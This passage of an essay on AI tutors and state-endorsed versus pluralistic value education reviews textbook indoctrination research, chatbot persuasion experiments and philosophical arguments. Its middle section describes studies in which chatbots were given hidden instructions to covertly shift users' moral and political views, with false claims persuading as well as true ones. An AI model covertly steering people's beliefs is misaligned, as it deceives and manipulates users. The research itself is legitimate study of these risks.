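"New textbooks" is 1 for a student who used them and 0 for one who did not, so β is the average effect of the new books. Provinces did not switch at random; richer ones tended to go first. This would distort the result only if something else changed the views of the first year group in a province to use the new books, but not the views of the year group before it.

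The answers came from an online survey in spring 2013 of undergraduates at Peking University, one of China's most selective universities. The researchers emailed every undergraduate, and 1,954 (18.6%) replied. The students most important to the comparison had left school roughly one to three years earlier, so the survey measured more than what they remembered on exam day.

The table gives effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. An effect of 0.25 would move a student from the middle of the group to above about 60% of it.

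| What the survey measured | Effect of the new textbooks | Clearly different from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in government officials | 0.25 | Yes |
| Belief that officials serve the public and that bribery is uncommon | 0.16 | Yes |
| Belief that China is democratic | 0.21 | Yes |
| Doubt about free markets | 0.19 | Yes |
| Doubt about ordinary people's political judgement | 0.16 | Borderline |
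| Inclusive view of China's ethnic groups | 0.06 | No |
| Feeling Chinese more than a citizen of the world | 0.07 | No |
| Concern for the environment | −0.16 | No |
| Avoiding stocks and bonds | 0.21 | Yes |
| Political activity, such as voting | 0.08 | No |
| Having worked with classmates from ethnic minorities | 0.01 | No |

The government changed students' views on politics and economics in much the way it wanted. Students saw China as more democratic and seemed more wary of democracy without limits, which is close to what the textbooks taught. The government largely failed to change their views on identity. The estimated effects on their environmental views were the opposite of what it intended, perhaps because students thought that protecting the environment would slow economic growth.

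Cantoni and colleagues also estimated what share of the students who would otherwise have rejected a view came to hold it. The median share across the questions was 8%, and the share was above 20% for more than a quarter of them. For comparison, they cite an estimate of 3% to 8% for the effect of the American channel Fox News on its audience.

The evidence on behaviour is weaker. Students who had used the new books were about five percentage points less likely to have bought stocks, which fits their doubts about markets. They were not clearly more active in politics, but students have few chances to take part. Beijing's last local election before the survey was in 2011, before the youngest of them had arrived.

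Several results suggest that students were not simply repeating what the textbook had taught them to write. Their answers were spread across the whole scale, and most questions did not resemble exam questions. Their trust in banks, charities and foreign investors did not change, so the books had not made them more trusting in general. Students who had specialised in science, for whom the politics exam mattered less, changed their views about as much as the rest on most topics.

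Part of the effect may have come from information rather than persuasion. Students who used the new books were more likely to know that China elects village heads, and someone who learns this has a reason to rate the country as more democratic. The study therefore measured the combined effect of indoctrination and ordinary teaching in a system where the state controlled the textbooks, and it can't separate the two.

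Peking University students are also unusual. They are very good at absorbing textbooks, which might make the effects larger than elsewhere, but they have a reputation for liberal views and so might be harder to persuade. Cantoni and colleagues suspect that other students would have shifted more, but the data cannot show whether they are right. A follow-up paper questionnaire reached 347 students who had ignored the online survey, and the effects were in the same direction on eight of twelve measures. When the researchers allowed each province its own trend over time, the effect on trust was still 0.22, but the effect on seeing China as democratic fell to 0.12 and became uncertain.

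The study's main limitation for the choice between endorsement and pluralism is that the state wrote both sets of books. The study measures the effect of a government changing its official message, and none of the students had pluralistic value education. Still, the results make it hard to argue that the content of the curriculum is irrelevant because teenagers ignore it. These students changed their minds even though they knew who had written their textbooks and had access to the internet.

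### What a chatbot can change, and for how long

Unlike a textbook, a chatbot can respond to a pupil's doubts, and China's 2026 plan calls for AI models that would teach political ideology this way. Three sets of experiments published in 2026 tested how much conversations with chatbots change adults' opinions.

The smallest of these studies is the only one about moral judgement. For *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recruited 53 adults at the University of Hong Kong, with an average age of 23. Participants read about events such as a teacher hitting a pupil's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class, and rated how immoral each was from 1 to 9. They then talked to a chatbot for five minutes. After four of the eight events, the chatbot had secret instructions to change the rating. It argued for leniency if the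 rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below. After the other four, it chatted about a neutral topic such as cats and dogs.

Ratings that started low rose from an average of 3.2 to 4.4 right after the conversation and to 4.7 two weeks later. Ratings that started high fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and then to 6.8. Teng and colleagues report these as large effects, between 0.7 and 1.6 standard deviations immediately and up to about 2 at the follow-up. But splitting the ratings into high and low leaves little variation within each group, so even a half-point change on a nine-point scale looks large when measured in standard deviations. The upward change also comes from only 26 people.

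Teng and colleagues' overall index shows a much less dramatic effect. It measures how far a rating moved in the direction the chatbot encouraged, as a percentage of the starting rating. The average was 8.7% straight after the conversation, compared with −2.0% for events followed by small talk. Two weeks later, the figures were 15.8% and 3.0%. They put these differences at 0.18 and 0.41 standard deviations, respectively.

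Regression to the mean may inflate even these figures. Someone who rates an event 8 today may be in a harsh mood, and is more likely to give a lower rating next time than a higher one. Very low ratings tend to rise for the same reason. The chatbot in this experiment always pushed towards the middle, so ordinary drift would look like persuasion. The control index doesn't correct for this, because it counts rises as positive and falls as negative, which lets drift from the two ends cancel out.

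Teng and colleagues checked for the problem by also splitting the control ratings into high and low. Neither group drifted within a session, so the immediate effect is probably real. Over the next two weeks, though, high control ratings also fell without any persuasion, while the ratings that the chatbot had lowered barely changed. The gap between the two therefore narrowed, which undercuts the paper's claim that the effect grew stronger with time and leaves it unclear how much of the effect remained.

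Another reason for caution about the result is that participants in the control condition never discussed the event. Thinking for five minutes about why a teacher might hit a pupil could soften a harsh judgement without any steering. A chatbot that discussed the same event even-handedly would have made a better comparison, and one closer to the choice schools face.

A far larger project gives better evidence on durability. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people across four experiments. In the first, British adults rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and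 been paid to research them. The debaters shifted opinion by 8.3 points relative to a neutral chat, and the AI shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

The AI's advantage seems to come from writing more, and faster. It wrote replies of about 294 words almost instantly, while debaters averaged 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length, it did no better than debaters they had coached. Across conditions, conversations with more checkable factual claims were more persuasive, and false claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones. People could barely tell which persuaders were making things up. A pupil who feels she has learned a lot from an AI tutor may therefore be a poor judge of whether what she learned is true.

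Most of the effect disappeared with time. Hackenburg and colleagues got new ratings from 2,782 of the participants five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. In a separate experiment, the AI was also better than professional fundraisers at persuading people to give more of a £1 bonus to charity. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

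A single conversation with a persuasive AI thus still has a small effect after most of a year. That is reassuring about a one-off lesson, but a tutor would return to the same theme many times.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested repeated exposure. The researchers built a general-purpose chatbot and gave 3,160 American registered voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The others used an ordinary version, and at the end some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

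Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the covert argument shifted answers by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by about 21. However, Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards, and Hackenburg's results suggest that most of it would fade.

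Covert persuasion failed partly because basic income rarely came up. The chatbot raised it in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. When the chatbot did bring it up, it spent a median of 54 words per conversation on it, against 212 in the open version. More exposure did not seem to help. People whose earlier chats offered more openings heard the argument more than twice as often as those with the fewest, but their views did not shift more.

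A school changes some of these conditions. Adults choose what to ask a chatbot, and on this platform only 0.04% of conversations were about abortion and 0.3% about immigration. A curriculum makes every pupil spend an hour on such a subject on a fixed date. Users of the covert version also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. A company that manipulates adults therefore risks losing them, but pupils can't easily leave a tutor that their school requires.

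A smaller experiment by the same team most closely resembles a lesson. During the settling-in period, the team paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that either presented it favourably or gave a balanced account of its pros and cons. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations compared with the balanced one, and the difference was still 0.10 three weeks later. One-sided and balanced instructions on an assigned topic therefore led to measurably different opinions among adults for at least a few weeks. The incidental signals in a tutor's maths exercises are more like the covert condition, and these results give little reason to think that such signals change minds quickly.

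### Does discussing values work better?

Researchers who study pluralistic value education usually test how well pupils reason, not which conclusions they reach, so their results are hard to compare with changes in political attitudes. The approach still needs evidence that it works, and the existing evidence is mixed.

*Improving children's collective and individual moral reasoning through small-group discussions* (Gasser, Preisig and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the better trials, which involved 704 Swiss children aged about ten in 41 classes. The researchers randomly assigned classes to normal language lessons or to a programme in which children spent a school year reading four books about friends who exclude others. Teachers learned to hand control of the discussion to the children, who practised asking open questions, giving reasons and challenging each other.

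At three points in the year, the children discussed and wrote about a story in which loyalty to friends conflicts with fairness. Those in the programme came to talk more, give more reasons and challenge each other more often, and they made about half as many claims without a reason. In their essays they gave 1.67 times as many moral justifications as the other children. Their odds of considering both fairness and loyalty were about twice as high.

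The study can't show whether these gains lasted, because the final test came in June, at the end of the same school year. The programme was also less neutral than the word "discussion" suggests. The researchers picked books that would lead children to criticise unfair exclusion, and they counted more appeals to fairness as progress. Most parents would agree with that aim, but an endorsed value still guided both the teaching and the marking.

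Older research on moral dilemmas found weaker and less consistent effects. Colby, Kohlberg and colleagues (1977) had ordinary teachers lead moral discussions in their own classrooms. They measured progress through Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral reasoning, which run from avoiding punishment to acting on general principles. Pupils advanced substantially in some classrooms and not in others. Progress was more likely with more discussions, a teacher who was good at drawing out reasons, and classmates who started at a wider range of stages.

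*Does Moral Education Improve Moral Judgment?* (1985) combined 55 studies that used the Defining Issues Test, a questionnaire about which considerations matter most in a dilemma. Discussing dilemmas had a modest effect on scores overall. Programmes worked better for adults than for younger people, which is discouraging for schools.

More directive approaches are not clearly more effective. Brown, McGrath and colleagues (2023) pooled 214 studies of character education, with more than 300,000 participants, and found an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations compared with no programme. Character education ranges from teaching particular virtues to discussing dilemmas, so this average doesn't show whether telling pupils to be honest works better than asking them to debate when honesty matters.

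In Philosophy for Children, a class discusses a concept such as truth, fairness or bullying, usually after a story or video. A first English trial of the programme, with 3,159 primary pupils in 48 schools, reported two months of additional progress in reading and maths. Schools Week reported that critics objected because the trial had no test of statistical significance, which would have shown whether chance could explain the gains.

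*Evaluation of philosophy for children* (Lord, Dirie and colleagues, 2021) reports a later, larger trial that did not reproduce the gains. Pupils made no additional progress in reading or maths, according to *Philosophy for Children effectiveness trial*, a summary by the Education Endowment Foundation, the charity that funded the trial. They were also no more likely to say that they were good at explaining their ideas or could work with someone who held different opinions.

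By contrast, 96% of the teachers who taught the programme thought that pupils had become more respectful of others' opinions. They may have noticed something that two survey questions missed, or they may have seen what they hoped to see after two years of effort. Of the 75 schools assigned to the programme, 35 were not running it at the expected level after two years, including six that never ran it. A programme that nearly half of willing schools struggle to run has a practical problem, even if it works well under ideal conditions. An AI tutor might be more consistent, since it needs no training days and would keep delivering the programme after a head teacher leaves.

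Other studies of Philosophy for Children have had much better results. Wei and Chen (2025), in *The Effects of Philosophy for Children on Children's Cognitive Development*, combined 33 studies and found an average effect of 0.59 standard deviations on skills such as reasoning and critical thinking. But the studies averaged fewer than 140 participants, and the smaller ones tended to report larger effects. This often happens when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. The large English trial is probably a better guide to what an ordinary school can expect, although it measured different skills.

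Researchers don't entirely agree on what a good discussion looks like, either. Gasser and colleagues counted it as progress when children built on one another's points. *Productive Discussion Moves in Groups Addressing Controversial Issues* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports on 51 Korean undergraduates who were recorded debating dilemmas about household robots. Building on ideas went with lower-quality discussion, while personal experience, emotion and open admissions of uncertainty went with higher quality. This small study can't establish causes, but it suggests that a tutor that asks only for reasons and evidence could leave out something useful.

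Almost all of this discussion took place between people. Colby's result on mixed classrooms suggests that pupils learn from classmates who reason differently, and Gasser and colleagues cite research in which children participated more actively with peers than with adults. A tutor that talks to one child at a time offers neither advantage, however fairly it presents the arguments. It can argue an opposing view, but the child knows that nobody in the conversation holds it. So the case for pluralistic teaching in class does not automatically apply to a pluralistic AI tutor.

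### No pupils in the chatbot experiments

The chatbot experiments described here involved adults, and the studies of children involved human teachers. Applying either set of results to an AI tutor means guessing how the effects would change with age, over time, and when values are mixed with other subjects.

Children might be easier to influence. They know less about most disputed topics, and in Hackenburg's experiments the AI's advantage over human persuaders was larger among people who knew less about the issue. But Cantoni and colleagues point to research suggesting that beliefs formed in the late teens and early twenties are especially likely to persist. Younger children's views may be less settled, so a tutor could change them more easily, but so could a later teacher, friend or video. Parents also correct what young children learn elsewhere.

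The longest chatbot experiment lasted eight weeks, but a child could use a school's tutor for ten years or more. Over that time, the effects might build up, or pupils might stop paying attention. Velez and colleagues found no clear growth in the effects from week to week, but pupils used the Chinese textbooks for three years, and teachers and a national exam reinforced the content. An AI tutor that follows an endorsed framework would probably have the same support, so the textbook study is a better guide to its effects than any of the chatbot experiments. Schools would not give that support to a tutor that only reflects its developer's leanings.

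Researchers have also mostly tested values separately from ordinary lessons. Participants knew they were discussing a policy or a moral dilemma, even if they didn't know which view the chatbot was meant to promote. A tutor mixes such discussions with help on fractions and French verbs, and a pupil who has found it right about fractions for years may trust it on religion too. Velez and colleagues found a somewhat larger effect among people who already trusted their chatbot (0.060 versus 0.021 standard deviations), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

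A useful trial would randomly assign schools to one of two tutors that differ only in whether they answer value-laden questions from a state-endorsed framework or a pluralistic one. Before the trial, at the end of the school year and a year later, researchers would record pupils' opinions and test how well they can explain a view they reject. They would also need a group that held the same discussions with a teacher and classmates who disagree, to find out whether the tutor adds anything.

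## What are the arguments for one endorsed framework?

What a school teaches can shape students' beliefs for years, as the study of China's politics textbooks found, so it matters who decides what is taught. Supporters of an endorsed framework give several reasons for involving the state. Some of these reasons support only a civic minimum, while others, if sound, would allow a government to teach a comprehensive doctrine.

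### A society needs some shared values

The French sociologist Émile Durkheim (1922), in *Education and Sociology*, argued that education prepares children for life in a particular society. His case for state control runs roughly as follows:

1. A society can exist only if its members share enough ideas and beliefs.
2. Children do not inherit these, so adults have to teach them.
3. If private individuals decided what each child learned, education would break up into conflicting fragments.
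4. The state should therefore make sure that every school teaches the shared beliefs.

Durkheim wanted the state to have a great deal of control over schools. He would have allowed private schools, because individuals innovate more readily than governments do, but only under state supervision and with state-certified teachers. He was much more cautious about state control of content. He thought the state should maintain the beliefs people already share and should not try to create new ones. He listed only respect for reason, for science, and for the ideas that support democratic morality, so even the strongest version of his argument supports something close to a civic minimum.

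AI tutors make the third premise more pressing, because thirty children with personal tutors could get thirty versions of the same lesson. Giving every child the same tutor would solve only part of the problem. Children learn tolerance partly by having to share a classroom with children from families they don't know. A tutor that talks to one child at a time can explain tolerance but can't provide that experience.

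Communitarians, who think modern societies stress individual rights too much and shared obligations too little, make a similar case. In *A Communitarian Position on Character Education*, Etzioni argues that American schools should teach the values the community shares, such as truthfulness and treating others with dignity. On the few contested values, he thinks schools should either let pupils learn both sides or openly leave the subject out. An AI tutor that followed this approach would teach pupils that stealing is wrong but would not steer them toward a view on abortion.

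Critics ask whose values these are, and suspect that people agree only on generalities. Etzioni answers that it would be real progress if everyone accepted the generalities and argued only about how to apply them. He also thinks people agree about particular cases more than critics expect, such as a boy who threatens his teacher with a knife or pupils who shout racial insults at a classmate. He is right about those cases, but his essay also shows how easily a list of shared values can grow to include disputed ones. It names illegitimacy and promiscuity alongside violence and drug abuse as signs of moral decline, and many parents who agree with him about the knife would object to a tutor that taught their child this view.

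Murphy (2013), in *Against Civic Schooling*, thinks partisanship of this kind is the usual result. He discusses the lessons American educators drew from the attacks of September 11, 2001, and argues that imposing partisan ideas of civic virtue on pupils betrays the trust that public schools depend on. Education Next's *Tug of War* also claims that teaching civic values is "at best ineffective". The textbook study makes that claim hard to maintain, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most social scientists in the field now think practices such as discussing controversial issues can influence students. Murphy's point about trust still holds, and it is more serious if the teaching works. The best protection is Durkheim's own rule that the state should stick to what people already share.

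Shared values can also conflict with the truth. Levisohn discusses the political theorist William Galston's claim that civic education cannot rest on rigorous, critical history and needs a nobler, more moralising account of a country's institutions and heroes. An AI tutor would struggle to maintain such an account. A pupil who has just heard about George Washington's love of liberty can ask whether he owned slaves, and the tutor would have to abandon the noble account, refuse to answer or lie. Levisohn thinks patriotic education can work without sacrificing critical inquiry in this way, and it will have to if the tutor takes follow-up questions.

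### The public has a right to a share in the decision

The American political philosopher Amy Gutmann, in *Democracy & Democratic Education* (1993), starts from authority instead of cohesion:

1. Education is a way of governing children, and it shapes the people who will later govern.
2. Parents, teachers and the public all have a legitimate interest in how it does so.
3. None of them can claim exclusive or final authority.
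4. Public officials who answer to citizens should therefore share authority over education with parents and teachers.

Gutmann reached this position by rejecting three simpler ones. In a "family state", the government teaches everyone a single good life. She objects that such societies have always been repressive, citing Puritan Salem and its witch hunts. A "state of families" leaves education entirely to parents, who may keep their children from learning about any other way of life. A "state of individuals" tries to stay neutral between ways of life, but she thinks this also shapes children's characters and neglects the virtues a democracy needs. Her alternative is "conscious social reproduction", in which citizens decide together what to pass on to the next generation and what to change.

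Gutmann sets two limits on how a majority may use this authority. Nonrepression forbids the state, or any group within it, from using education to restrict rational deliberation about different ways of life and kinds of society. It also requires schools to develop pupils' ability to deliberate. Nondiscrimination forbids denying any educable child an education good enough for taking part in democratic politics. Without this second limit, a state could keep its best teaching for favoured groups and repress the others by neglecting them.

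Under the principle of nonrepression, an elected parliament could order every AI tutor to teach honesty, nonviolence and tolerance, and to explain the reasons for them. The principle even requires this, since people who lie to or threaten each other cannot deliberate. But the parliament could not forbid tutors to discuss the case for abolishing the monarchy, however large the majority behind the ban, because that would stop pupils from considering a different way to organise their society.

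Orders about disputed history are harder to judge. Gutmann approvingly describes a Brooklyn high school lesson on whether the United States was right to bomb Hiroshima. The teacher kept asking questions such as "How do you know?" instead of lecturing, and most of the students tried out different points of view. A government could require a tutor to hold that discussion and get the facts right. But an order to tell pupils whether the bombing was right would be hard to reconcile with her standard.

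Nonrepression also counts against a tutor that does pupils' reasoning for them, however fair its arguments are to every side.

Nondiscrimination would also rule out a tutor that debated civics with pupils at successful schools but drilled rules into the rest, much as ChatGPT's mathematics plans treated "struggling" schools differently. It would rule out a tutor that was frank about a government in English but flattering about it in a pupil's home language. Both tutors would deny some children an education for citizenship.

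Galston thinks Gutmann asks too much of schools. In his view, citizens of a representative democracy mainly need to choose representatives wisely and judge how they perform. He adds that people can tolerate their neighbours while remaining certain that their own way of life is correct, so schools should not lead pupils to question the one they inherited. Gutmann replies that people need many of the same abilities to choose between good societies as to choose between good lives. She also argued in *Civic Education and Social Diversity* (1995) that civic education with purely political aims need not leave more room for diversity than civic education that aims at autonomy.

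The overlap is only partial. A tutor can help a devout pupil compare two candidates' records on housing without asking her to defend her faith. Galston's position therefore gives a tutor a civic minimum to teach. Gutmann's position goes further and requires the tutor to introduce the pupil to other ways of life, without telling her which to choose. Stephen Macedo wants schools to form committed liberal citizens and to challenge insular communities, according to *Diversity and Distrust*, The Wilson Quarterly's review of his book. He also warns against "civic totalism", a democratic vision so comprehensive that it overrides people's particular attachments.

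### Young children need habits before they can weigh arguments

In the 1970s, the British philosopher R. S. Peters asked how a child might "enter the palace of Reason through the courtyard of Habit and Tradition". Harðarson (2021), in *The Paradox of Moral Education and Locke’s Second Perfection*, finds an answer in the work of John Locke. Locke thought that people act on whatever makes them most uneasy at the time. A drunkard can see that drink is ruining his health and his estate, yet thirst still drives him to the tavern at the usual hour. To escape, he would have to hold the desire off long enough to think, and then care enough about his conclusion to act on it. Locke called this rational control of the will a second perfection, beyond the simple freedom to do as one wants. Harðarson's summary of the argument amounts to this:

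1. People whose will does not follow their reasoning are at the mercy of whims and impulses.
2. Nobody learns to govern the will by reasoning without early training in habits.
3. Without such training, people therefore remain at the mercy of whims and impulses.

This is a good argument for forming children's habits, but it is not enough on its own to justify an endorsed framework. Locke wrote his advice in letters to a friend about raising a young gentleman, and nothing in it requires the state to choose the habits or to choose the same ones for everybody. Self-control also leaves open what a person will use it for. Etzioni, who relies on a modern version of the argument, admits that character in this sense is "contentless". It helps someone tell the truth when doing so is difficult, but does not teach her that the truth is worth the difficulty.

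Critics of character education often suspect that conservatives will choose the values it leaves unspecified. Haldane (2026) answers that any link between character education and conservatism is accidental, since socialists and progressive liberals can also believe in forming character, and some have.

The deeper worry is that early habits may be too strong to question later. Curren (1998) presents this as a dilemma in *Critical Thinking and the Unity of Virtue*. If the morality people grow up with limits their ability to criticise it, they cannot find out whether it is defective. If it leaves them free to criticise it, critical thinking may undermine it, and clever people may start to cheat while benefiting from everyone else's honesty.

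Curren offers four solutions. A society's basic principles may already be right, so moral progress only requires applying them better. People may see faults in their morality that they cannot yet feel, and leave the next generation to correct them. A community may adopt new binding laws that give its members a reason to behave better. The suggestion he finds in some ways most attractive is to make giving and asking for reasons one of a child's earliest habits, so that the child grows up practising both honesty and criticism.

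An AI tutor could support that last habit by asking "why?" about a sum or a playground quarrel, and by always giving reasons for its own rules. It is less suited to forming habits of conduct. Etzioni thinks experience teaches values far better than lectures and textbooks do, and his favourite example is a team that loses because its members played as individuals. A tutor can still affect habits through praise. Locke thought nothing helped a child towards self-mastery as much as a love of praise, and a tutor praises children many times a day.

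The formation argument justifies teaching only a limited set of values. Curren reports that when American school districts brought parents and others together to choose core values, the initial worry about "whose values" gave way to a consensus that hardly varied between districts. The lists covered a civic minimum and some personal virtues, including nonviolence and mutual respect, but left out beliefs about sexual orientation, gender roles and what makes a family. The argument also weakens as students get older. It can justify telling a six-year-old firmly not to lie, but it gives little support to a tutor that tells a sixteen-year-old what to think about euthanasia.

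### Voters can remove a government

No school is free of values, as Etzioni says, and the experiments on training data and post-training suggest that no language model is either. Supporters of public control build on that:

1. Every tutor conveys some values, whether or not anybody chose them.
2. If no public body decides which, they will come from the company behind the model, which may be foreign.
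3. Voters can question and replace an elected government, but they cannot replace a company's executives.
4. An elected body is therefore a better source of a tutor's values than a company.

Gutmann defended a similar view before schools had chatbots, when she argued against plans to privatise education. She argued that a democratic government may pay others to run its schools or its police but remains responsible for the public purposes they serve. She expected officials to be tempted to hand over the responsibility along with the money. El Salvador's agreement with xAI named no values for Grok to convey in the country's schools, which leaves room for the government to hand that responsibility to the company.

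Even if an elected body is a better choice than a company, it can still be a bad one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the political theorist Sheldon Wolin's warning that when those in power define a community's identity, the result may reflect "the needs of power". A ministry that controls the system prompt of every tutor in the country could change that prompt the month before an election. Supporters can answer that the ministry should therefore publish the prompt, let courts review it and give teachers and parents a share in the decision, as Gutmann recommends. A company's prompt carries the same danger and is usually subject to fewer of these checks.

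A larger problem with the accountability argument is that it only addresses who should choose the values an AI tutor conveys. A parliament could use its authority to require a tutor that presents several reasonable views and to fine suppliers whose products take sides. Accountability is therefore a strong reason for public control over AI tutors, but it is no reason to prefer an endorsed framework over pluralistic value education.

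### Every pupil should get the same answer

Durkheim thought it evident that a child's education should not depend on where she was born or who her parents are. This seems to support having every AI tutor answer from the same framework. Pupils are future citizens with equal standing, and public schools owe them equal treatment. A tutor whose answers depend on a pupil's wording, language or neighbourhood does not treat pupils equally.

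In the nineteenth century, the American reformer Horace Mann promoted "common schools" that would educate all children together, whatever their religion or social position. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, these schools stressed Protestantism at the expense of Catholicism, and a separate system of Catholic schools grew up in response. Catholic children had to adapt much more than Protestant children to the same lessons.

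In *Educating for Individual Freedom and Democratic Citizenship* (2010), Gutmann accepts that no values suit every culture equally well, but she thinks people from many cultures can defend some values, above all civic equality, the idea that citizens should treat each other as equals. Communities can teach towards this aim in different ways. For instance, a history course can recognise what various groups have contributed without treating every practice as equally valuable or presenting racism as one culture among others.

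This suggests that a tutor should apply the same standard to every pupil but let its answers vary where necessary. Facts should be the same for everyone, so two pupils who ask whether their government shot protesters should hear the same account, whichever language they use. On a disputed moral question, equal treatment means that each pupil hears the opposing arguments presented equally well. A pluralistic tutor can meet that requirement, while a tutor that tells every child that her family's religion is false would fail it despite being consistent.

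### The state as moral educator

Many older defences of state moral education begin with an account of a good life, rather than with equal citizens who disagree, and give rulers the task of helping people to live that life. Political philosophers call this perfectionism.

Aristotle argued in *Politics* that a city has one end, and that its citizens are parts of it and belong to it more than to themselves or their families. He concluded that education should be public and the same for everyone. He complained that in most cities each parent taught his own children whatever he liked, and he praised Sparta for doing better. His premises, if true, support teaching a comprehensive doctrine, because they make every part of a citizen's life the city's concern. Few people now accept these premises. Families at an ordinary school hold different views of what life is for, and many liberals would add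 that a state should not impose one such view on people who reasonably reject it.

Mencius, a Confucian philosopher of the fourth century BC, argued that rulers have a duty to provide moral teaching. In *Teng Wen Gong I*, a chapter of his recorded conversations (translated by James Legge, Chinese Text Project), he advises a duke to set up schools. He says people have a moral nature, but become "almost like the beasts" if they have food, warm clothes and comfortable homes without any teaching. In his view, a good ruler cares about teaching as much as about the harvest. The legendary sage Shun therefore appointed a Minister of Instruction to teach affection between father and son, righteousness between sovereign and minister, separate functions for husband and wife, order between old and young, and fidelity between friends.

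Confucian moral teaching goes far beyond a civic minimum, since it covers marriage and family life as well as politics. But it also restricts the ruler. Mencius argued that a ruler must first secure people's livelihood, because people without a secure living will do anything, and a ruler who lets them sink into crime and then punishes them has trapped them. The teaching was meant to make people "possessors of themselves".

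The *Xue Ji*, an ancient Confucian text on education (Chinese Text Project), says that a ruler who wants to transform his people must start with the school. It also says that a good teacher "leads and does not drag", and opens the way without taking the pupil to the end of it, so that the pupil has to think. Even the emperor did not treat his own teacher as a subject, whereas a ministry that writes an AI tutor's instructions has a servant rather than a teacher it must respect. The text also lists learning alone, without friends, among the things that make teaching fail, which is a concern if pupils study alone with an AI tutor.

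The philosopher Joseph Chan thinks a modern society with many religions could still use Confucian ideas, according to *Confucian Perfectionism*, a review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Under his "moderate" perfectionism, a government would promote Confucian values such as benevolence one at a time, with reasons that do not depend on accepting Confucianism as a whole. He also thinks civic education works better as education in living well, because many people want to be good more than they want to be good citizens. A tutor might interest a bored fourteen-year-old more by asking what makes someone a good friend than by explaining the duties of a voter.

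The reviewer doubts that the values can be separated from the doctrine. Words like "benevolence" and "harmony" get their meaning from the Confucian tradition, and without it they may be too vague to guide anyone. This is a particular problem for an AI tutor, which has to say something definite when a pupil asks whether she should report a friend for bullying. If the ministry has supplied only the word "harmony", the model will interpret it based on its training, so a company's defaults would determine what the state-endorsed value means.

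### When the endorsing state is not democratic

Gutmann considers imperial China, where for thirteen centuries the state supported schools and ran examinations that opened government offices to people of merit. She thinks this might be the best that a society without democratic government could hope for. At its best, the system let many people improve their social position. But the state still took over decisions that belong to citizens, including how to educate the next generation. It also removed the strongest political reason for teaching children to deliberate, since they would never govern.

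An authoritarian government therefore cannot rely on Gutmann's argument. It cannot rely on the accountability argument either, because voters can no more remove the government than they can remove a foreign company. Parents may be able to stop using a company's product, but they cannot opt out of a tutor that the state requires.

The shared-life argument seems to apply even in a one-party state, because people there also have to live together. But the shared beliefs are hard to identify. Durkheim described his principles as shared by everybody, "or at least that no one defies openly". In a country that punishes dissent, no one openly defies the official doctrine, so by that test a government could count all of it as shared. The case for honesty and nonviolence is stronger, since their value does not depend on who rules.

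Much the same applies to early habits. Children everywhere need to learn self-control, but Curren's dilemma has no good solution where nobody may criticise the official morality. Equal treatment offers even less protection, because a government can treat all pupils alike by telling them the same lie about a massacre.

Aristotle argued that education should mould citizens to suit their form of government, in oligarchies as well as democracies. Of the older arguments for a single framework, his looks the most convenient for an autocrat. But he did not think that a good citizen is always a good person. He thought the two coincide only under a mixed constitution whose citizens both rule and obey, so a tutor could produce model citizens of a bad state without making them good people.

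Confucian arguments also give governments less support than they seem to. Mencius judged rulers by how their people lived. Chan goes further and defends competitive elections because he thinks they come closer than the alternatives to the Confucian ideal, in which rulers serve the people and the people willingly accept them. He does not think everyone must have an equal say, and he proposes an unelected second legislative chamber. Even so, a government that cites Confucius as its authority to teach morals has accepted a standard for rulers that it may fail to meet.

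An elected government will not necessarily respect Gutmann's limits. She warns that dominant groups in democracies also use schools to keep their power, treating children as a mere means of passing it on. A simple way to check an AI tutor for this in any country is to ask it for the best case against the party in power, in every language the pupils speak, and see whether it gives one.

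## What are the arguments against one endorsed framework?

An AI tutor could present the opposition's case fairly and still teach every child in the country the same view of how to live. Critics of endorsed frameworks object to this even when an elected government chose the view and most parents like it. The philosophers and political theorists who made the main objections were writing about schools and human teachers, so applying their arguments to an AI tutor is an inference.

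### Mill on moulding citizens

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill wanted the state to make education compulsory, but he did not want it to run the schools. In *On Liberty* (1859), he called it a moral crime to have a child without being able to provide it with food and instruction. He thought the state should enforce this duty if a father neglected it and help poor families with the fees, but let parents choose the school.

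Mill valued variety in character and opinion, and he thought it depended on variety in education. He called a general state education "a mere contrivance for moulding people to be exactly like one another". Whoever held power, whether a king, a priesthood or the majority, would choose the mould. The better such schools worked, the closer they would come to a "despotism over the mind". Mill would accept state schools only as "one among many competing experiments", or where nobody else could provide decent ones.

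A state that requires education without providing it needs some way to check that children are learning. Mill proposed yearly public examinations, starting with reading. On religion, politics and other disputed topics, they would test knowledge of which opinions people hold and on what grounds, not which opinions are true. An atheist could take an exam on the evidence for Christianity, as long as nobody required him to profess belief in it.

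Defenders of an endorsed framework can reply that variety does not sustain a democracy by itself. Macedo argues in *Diversity Within the Bounds of Justice* that democracies depend on public support for liberal values and on minimally competent voters, and that no country can take these for granted. This is a good argument for teaching a civic minimum. Mill objected to the state biasing people's conclusions on "disputed subjects", and few people dispute that children should learn not to steal. But it does not justify teaching a comprehensive doctrine, because voters can support democracy and choose competently without agreeing about how to live.

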